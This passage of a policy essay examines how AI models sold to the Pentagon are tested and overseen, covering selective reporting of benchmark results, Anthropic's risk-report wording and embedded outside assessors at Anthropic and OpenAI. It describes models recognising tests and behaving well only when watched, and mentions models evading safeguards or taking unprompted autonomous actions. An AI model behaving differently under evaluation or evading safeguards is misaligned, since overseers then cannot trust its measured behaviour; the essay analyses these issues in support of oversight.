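The Pentagon would answer that it objected to a supplier deciding how the military may use software, not to hearing about errors. That distinction is fair, because a company can report that its model misidentifies one target in 20 and leave the decision to the buyer. How officials treat a company that does this would be better evidence of their willingness to hear bad news than their fight with Anthropic is.

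### Why passing a test means less for a language model

Testers could check the Sergeant York against each of its 163 specifications, though people argued about the result. A tool to "enhance military decision making" has no such list. People will ask it to plan convoys, translate documents, write performance reviews and do things that nobody thought of when the contract was signed, and good scores on planning convoys don't guarantee good translations.

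Rare mistakes are especially hard to rule out. To be 95 percent sure that a model makes a dangerous mistake less than once in 10,000 requests, a tester needs about 30,000 requests with no such mistake, because (1 − 0.0001)³⁰⁰⁰⁰ is about 0.05. Someone has to judge all 30,000 answers, and two experts would disagree about many of them. GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's portal for unclassified work, is meant for more than 3 million people (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*). If they made a million requests a day, a once-in-10,000 mistake would happen about 100 times a day.

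Even a thorough test soon goes out of date. A gun mostly stays as it was when the buyer accepted it, but AI companies release new models several times a year, and the military wants them. A presidential memorandum of June 2026 ordered the Pentagon to review its procurement so that it can adopt the most advanced models quickly. A new version may be better on average but worse at something a particular unit relies on. The same version can also behave differently when someone changes its standing instructions or connects it to a new database.

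Rerunning the whole test after every change would take little effort beyond judging the answers and writing new questions to replace any the developers had seen.

A model may also behave differently in tests because it recognizes them. OpenAI and Anthropic have both published examples in which a model wrote in its reasoning that it was probably being tested. Suppose a model does something its users have forbidden in 4 percent of real tasks, but recognizes three quarters of the tests and behaves perfectly in those. Testers will then measure a failure rate of 0.25 × 4 = 1 percent. Running more of the same tests would make this estimate more precise without correcting the error, and the developer could report it in good faith.

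The best remedy is a test that looks like ordinary work. The Pentagon is better placed than the companies to build one because it has the real requests from its own networks. Before switching to a new version of a model, it could give that version a random sample of last month's requests, plus a few that the model should decline, and compare the answers with the old version's. To test agents, it would need copies of the systems they work in, so that a mistake doesn't delete a real file. The scores would also be more useful to the people who rely on the model, because the test would cover the work they do.

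### Who checks the claims

The Chief Digital and AI Office (CDAO) manages the four agreements and is also supposed to speed up the Pentagon's adoption of AI. When it signed the first agreement in June 2025, important posts were vacant and there were rumors that the office might be cut or merged. Breaking Defense commented that managing a major contract hardly guaranteed the office's survival, "but it helps". This gave the office a stake in the prototypes' success, much as the Navy's program office had a stake in the minehunter's 75 hours.

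Khlaaf observed in 2025 that tests and risk assessments typically take much longer than the four contracts' schedule seemed to allow, according to DefenseScoop's *Experts worry about transparency, unforeseen risks as DOD forges ahead*. The Brennan Center's *Business of Military AI* makes a broader complaint, that many claims about military AI's effectiveness remain untested.

ChatGPT and Grok joined Gemini on GenAI.mil in August 2026 after clearing Impact Level 5, the Pentagon's security standard for cloud systems that hold sensitive but unclassified data. The standard concerns whether outsiders can get at the data, so a model could meet it and still give false answers.

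The OpenAI amendment of February 2026 has a section called "System Oversight", which might describe better checks, but the government blacked out all of it. The documents released so far for Google and xAI have no such section. The Intercept was still waiting for their equivalent agreements on classified networks, which may include one.

Section 1533 of the fiscal 2026 defense act requires a team from across the Pentagon to write a common framework for assessing models. The framework must cover performance standards, testing procedures, security and compliance with the department's ethical principles for AI, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026). The head of CDAO leads the team, so the office that buys the models will also lead the work on how to assess them.

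The Pentagon had until June 1, 2026, to set up the team, and the framework is due by June 1, 2027. The OpenAI prototype agreement ends two weeks after that, on June 15, so nearly all of it could run before the Pentagon has a standard method of judging it. Assessments of the major AI systems in use are not due until January 2028.

Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026), in *The NDAA*, a commentary on the act, note that Congress set no minimum standard of performance and left terms such as "governance structures" undefined. They accept that a numerical standard written into law would soon be obsolete. More worryingly, they note that the definition of a major system covers only systems with at least 500 users a year in the department and excludes those still in research or testing. GenAI.mil would easily qualify, but a model that helps 40 analysts choose targets might not, even though its mistakes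 could do far more harm.

The team writing the framework will also be working under leaders who value speed. In a January 2026 strategy memo, Hegseth wrote that "speed wins" and argued that the risks of moving too slowly "outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", meaning models that don't quite do what people intend. That may be right for software that fills in travel forms, where a person can correct a bad answer, but it is harder to defend for targeting, where a good framework would require more evidence. Under Section 1533, the team must set the level of assessment according to the risk of each use.

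Other parts of the government could supply a second opinion. The National Security Agency, which belongs to the Pentagon but didn't sign these agreements, has a key role in a new federal program for testing AI models. The program is voluntary, and the agency's deputy director did not say which companies had joined, according to DiMolfetta (2026), in *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*. (Some AI companies also admit outside assessors of their own choosing.)

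The House Armed Services Committee's *H.R. 8800—National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* summarizes two proposals in the House bill with competing aims, as they stood in May 2026. One would have CDAO set up a way to approve and deploy new models rapidly. The other would create a program to report, track and fix incidents and vulnerabilities in the department's AI, from development through daily use. The reporting program could give the Pentagon the record of real failures it needs to check the companies' briefings, provided that users report failures even in tools they have come to depend on.

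In October 2026, Senators Jim Banks and Kirsten Gillibrand proposed a separate Senate bill that would require large AI contractors themselves to report past evasions of safeguards, unprompted autonomous actions and other "concerning" behavior by their models. Vincent reports that the contractors would have to report any new such behavior within seven days of finding it material. They would also have to certify every 90 days that their submissions were still accurate and complete.

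The bill would cover companies that have AI deals worth $100 million or more and meet other conditions. All four of the 2025 agreements are large enough if officials count each deal's maximum value, but OpenAI's was about $98 million short in March 2026 if they count only the money committed.

The requirement that the list be "complete" could matter more than the deadlines. Selective reporting is normally difficult to punish, but once a company has certified that its list is complete, any omission it knows about makes the certificate false, and investigators can compare the certificate with the company's internal logs. However, a company can report only the evasions it knows about, so one that hardly looks for them can honestly certify a short list. The bill would therefore work better alongside a required set of tests, which section 1533 could provide from 2027.

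## Selective reporting of AI test results outside defense

The Pentagon keeps its briefings from AI companies secret, but the same companies publish test results for customers, investors and the press. A good score can be very valuable to a developer even when no contract pays for it. Two cases from 2025 and 2026 show what developers leave out, because someone outside each company saw more than it had published.

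### Twenty-seven versions of one model

Chatbot Arena, a website launched in 2023, lets anyone ask a question and vote for the better of two anonymous answers from different AI models. LMArena, which runs the site, turns the votes into a score for each model, on a scale like that used for chess ratings. A model with a 100-point lead over another should beat it about 64 percent of the time, excluding ties. By early 2025 the press and the AI industry treated the ranking as the standard comparison of chatbots, so a high place at launch was good publicity.

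*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) analyzed about 2 million head-to-head contests on Chatbot Arena between January 2024 and April 2025, covering 243 models from 42 developers. It found that a few large developers, notably Meta, Google, OpenAI and Amazon, had privately tested many unreleased variants on the site and could choose to publish only the best score. Meta tested 27 variants in one month before it released Llama 4. Visitors to the site saw only the published score and couldn't tell how many variants the developer had tested.

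Several of the researchers work for Cohere, an AI company that competes in the ranking. They began the study after noticing that the site seemed to show one of Cohere's models to voters less often than rivals' models. They disclose this in the paper. The site's operators disputed much of what they found.

The main dispute is over how much a developer gains by publishing only its best variant. Singh and colleagues simulated a developer with ten variants and found a gain of about 100 points. LMArena objects in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the simulation drew the scores from a bell curve whose width the researchers chose arbitrarily. LMArena estimates that the gain is about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and that it shrinks to nothing as new users vote.

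The two estimates make different assumptions about the variants. If all the variants are equally good, the highest score is due to luck. A score based on 3,000 votes has a standard error of about 6 points, so the luckiest of 50 identical variants should score roughly 14 points too high, which is close to LMArena's figure. For the best of ten to gain 100 points, the scores must have a standard deviation of about 65 points. With thousands of votes per variant, a spread that large is possible only if some variants are much better at winning votes than others.

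LMArena argues that it is good to help developers find their best models, which is true if the developer then releases the model that won. In April 2025 Meta's Llama 4 Maverick rose to second place on LMArena, and users were puzzled because they preferred some of the models ranked below it. According to the news report *Researchers Say the Most Popular Tool for Grading AIs Unfairly Favors Meta*, this may be because Meta had entered a slightly different version, "optimized for conversationality". If so, the score was accurate, but it was for a model that users couldn't get.

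Large developers also received more of the questions that users typed into Arena. Singh and colleagues estimate that Google and OpenAI each got about a fifth of the total. When the researchers raised the share of Arena data in a model's training from zero to 70 percent, its win rate on ArenaHard, a related test, rose from 23.5 to 49.9 percent. LMArena replied that ArenaHard has 500 fixed questions and an AI judge, so the result doesn't show a gain in human votes. The objection to the number is fair, but a developer with more of the questions could still plausibly train a model to answer them better. The Pentagon runs the same risk when it shares test questions with the companies it will grade.

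Part of the dispute was only about which models to call open. LMArena accused the researchers of putting the share of open models at 8.8 percent when it was 40.9 percent. The lower figure covers only fully open-source models. The researchers' total is 38.6 percent when it includes models that anyone can download but whose training data or code is private.

LMArena also denied favoring anyone. It said that it had published its policy on unreleased models in March 2024, that any developer could submit as many variants as the site had room for, and that it had helped Cohere test nine in early 2025. Singh and colleagues explain that they entered private variants to measure the effect. But LMArena's policy was also to publish results only for publicly available models, so under that policy the scores of variants that developers abandoned stayed private.

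Singh and colleagues asked the operators to publish every score permanently and to cap private testing, for example at three variants at a time. LMArena promised neither in its reply. It did promise that if a developer had tested more than 10 variants in parallel, it would mark the score as provisional until 2,000 people had voted after the release. Previously, the votes that picked the winning variant could also count toward its score at launch. The new label corrects for the luck that can help a variant win, but it doesn't apply to developers who test 10 or fewer variants in parallel.

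The site, now called Arena, treats an unreleased model's score as preliminary under a policy dated April 30, 2026. The developer must keep the model available to the site for at least 30 days and publicly announce that everyone will be able to use it within two weeks of the score's release. If the developer withdraws the model early, Arena removes it from the ranking. These rules make it harder for a developer to get a score for a model it never releases.

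The study shows that large developers will test many versions and publish one when the rules let them, even with no payment at stake. It doesn't show what they would have done for a milestone payment. A payment would give developers more reason to report selectively, but firing another missile costs far more than testing another chatbot, and a buyer could demand a list of every variant, which visitors to a free website can't do.

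### "Not yet by a factor of 2"

A developer's report on its own risks is harder to check than a ranking, because the company keeps most of the evidence internal. In August 2026 Anthropic published a Risk Report that discussed how much AI was speeding up its research. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reports that the company said AI had significantly sped up the research, but did not yet believe that AI had doubled its speed. The speed matters because a company whose models help build their successors may move faster than anyone can assess the risks.

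METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that tests advanced AI models, read a private version of the same report. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, compares it with the public version. The public version described the speed-up as "not yet by a factor of 2". The private version gave a central estimate just below two, which Anthropic thought was more likely too high than too low. But Anthropic also wrote there that it seemed "plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from figures in the private version that one of the company's leading indicators implied a speed-up of 1.97. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

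METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on November 5, agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from its July models were low, but considers it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

The public wording wasn't false, since it matched Anthropic's best estimate. But it left out the company's doubt, which mattered because the estimate was so close to two. This is a mild case of selective reporting, and it came to light because an outsider could compare the two versions. Anthropic could fairly answer that it expected any error to be on the high side, so "less than two" was its honest judgment. On that view, METR and Anthropic had the same data but disagreed about how to describe the estimate.

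METR also made its own assessment of the speed-up. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR had the equivalent of roughly two and a half full-time employees at Anthropic for about eleven weeks, until late October. They held about 15 interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and AI use. Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though 1.3 or 3 times as fast would not have surprised them.

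The benchmark estimate is uncertain. METR's main analysis gives a speed-up of 1.9, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Alternative analyses give values from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gives 1.4. The assessment also covers a later date and a different quantity than the August report, so it can't show that the report was wrong. METR measured how much faster the models were improving for any reason, and guessed that AI accounted for about 80 percent of the acceleration. The two versions of the August report are better evidence of understatement.

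Readers can't check most of the reasoning in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR says it could share its main conclusions freely, but that Anthropic had redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it aimed to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". METR listed important evidence that it could and could not discuss, and acknowledged that readers would have to rely on its judgment "much more than would be ideal".

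Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, replied that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. According to Brinsa, who cites the Associated Press, McCandlish accepted that the redactions made the work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to go faster. That reason is plausible, but it would also justify removing almost any good evidence about what sped up the research, so an outsider can't tell whether Anthropic removed more than it needed to.

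This was the second time in a year that METR had criticized the same part of Anthropic's reporting. In May, METR (2026) found that the section on automated research in the February report did not adequately support its conclusion. Two criticisms of one company are not enough to estimate how often AI developers, or even Anthropic alone, distort their reporting. Counting such cases across companies would also be misleading, because a company that never shows outsiders its private report can't be caught this way.

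### Assessors inside the companies

The terms of METR's reviews at Anthropic changed a good deal during 2026. For an evaluation of the model Claude Mythos 5.1, published in September, METR (2026) drafted a summary that Anthropic could review and edit. Anthropic supplied most of the evidence, including scores on 212 benchmarks, though METR also ran a few tests of its own. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was based only on the company's internal report. Anthropic could veto that review or redact any part of it, but it redacted nothing.

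Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced wider terms on October 15, with "employee-like access" for a METR team. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the team's six members use the company's offices and equipment. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that Anthropic can no longer veto the team's reports but can still require certain redactions. Anthropic had not used its veto on the earlier review, but it redacted heavily three weeks after the announcement.

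METR took no payment for the November assessment, only free use of Anthropic's models, mostly for analyzing data. Anthropic could turn down individual requests for information, although Brinsa reports that METR got more access than it expected. METR did not ask for or receive a chance to run the unreleased models itself.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised similar access in September. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on November 16, names four organizations: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes the terms of its six-week pilot in the most detail, and states that they are not comparable to employee-like access:

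- Transluce takes no payment. OpenAI covers computing costs and provides equipment and a workspace.
- OpenAI approves the individual staff members, and decides on any request for more access.
- Transluce can study a handful of models and run some of its own tests on them. It can also read their raw reasoning, selected internal evaluations and many transcripts of earlier runs.
- OpenAI sees the report before release and can request redactions of non-public information. Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally.
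- A safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board receives the full, unredacted findings.

The ban on publishing results about internal models is a serious limit because internal models may include a company's newest ones. OpenAI can also ask assessors to delay publication.

Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a longer project: six people will spend four months looking for signs that models try to undermine the controls on them. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) quotes Apollo's terms on redaction. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but it may not ask for a removal simply because a finding is unfavorable. Apollo can't publish what it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, so an engineer's remark about a bad test run might never become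 public.

Critics of the program think the access is too narrow. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, says that no assessor can read the company's internal messages and that only two of the four seem able to talk to employees. She argues that these conversations help assessors find their blind spots. OpenAI told NPR that assessors can ask to speak to people not on the approved list. It also said that no standards yet exist for this kind of work and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

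Within three weeks, Apollo and OpenAI were publicly disputing the terms of their agreement. In *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit*, Faisal (2026) quotes Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, as saying OpenAI had interpreted the whole assessment as covering "one part of one model's training". OpenAI called this a mischaracterization. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reports that the limits on access could prevent Apollo from reaching a definitive finding. Publishing the agreed scope would show which side is right.

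Readers know about this dispute because Apollo kept the right to explain the conditions and limits of its work. Transluce will likewise report which requests OpenAI declined. These rights are valuable because when an assessor reports that a company refused its request for particular results, readers know those results are missing and can draw their own conclusions.

### Compared with the Gujarat auditors

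The audit reform in Gujarat assigned auditors at random, paid them centrally, checked their work with repeat measurements and gave them a bonus for accuracy. The new arrangements at the AI companies include only some of these measures.

| | Gujarat's new rules | METR at Anthropic | Transluce and Apollo at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the assessor | Researchers, at random | Anthropic | OpenAI |
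| Who pays | A central pool, at a flat rate | No fee; Anthropic provides model use, equipment and offices | No fee for Transluce; OpenAI provides computing and equipment |
| Second measurement | Colleges repeated a random 20 percent of readings | METR reanalyzed company data but did not run the unreleased models | Assessors can run their own tests on selected models |
| Who gets the findings | The regulator | The public, with redactions | The public, with redactions; a board committee gets Transluce's in full |

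The clearest difference is who chooses the auditor. A plant in Gujarat had to accept the auditor it was given, while Anthropic and OpenAI invited theirs. Random assignment would be difficult with so few qualified groups, and METR already works at both companies. But an outside body could still choose among the groups, and it might have avoided Goodfire, which OpenAI chose. Mowshowitz cites a report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. Goodfire's findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, and Mowshowitz thinks the arrangement looks much like contract work.

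Working without a fee removes the most obvious reason to please the company, but it doesn't fully replace a central pool. The Gujarat pool covered the cost of a proper audit, while an unpaid assessor has to find that money elsewhere. The assessor also still needs the company to grant it access. Transluce hopes to begin a larger study at OpenAI in early 2027, on terms the two have not settled, so it will be negotiating for access at about the time it writes up its first findings.

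The AI arrangements could improve most easily by having assessors repeat the measurements themselves. The colleges in Gujarat took fresh samples, whereas METR worked from the company's own records. That was enough to find the gap between the private and public versions of the August report, but it would not reveal a mistake in the underlying scores. OpenAI's assessors can run new tests, but only on models and evaluations that OpenAI has agreed to show them. An assessor would come much closer to what the colleges did by rerunning a random sample from a complete log of the company's internal tests.

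Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, compared embedded assessors to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks, but a bank can't remove its supervisors. Anthropic made its commitment unilaterally, and before the company published its terms, Gyges (2026) argued in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that Anthropic could revoke METR's authority at any time. Gyges also doubts METR's independence because METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. Under its published terms, Transluce can appeal to OpenAI's executives and the board committee, but the terms don't cover whether OpenAI can end the pilot early.

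The best evidence against Gyges so far is that METR has not lost its place because of its criticism. METR criticized Anthropic's February report in May, and by the autumn Anthropic had given METR more access and dropped the veto.
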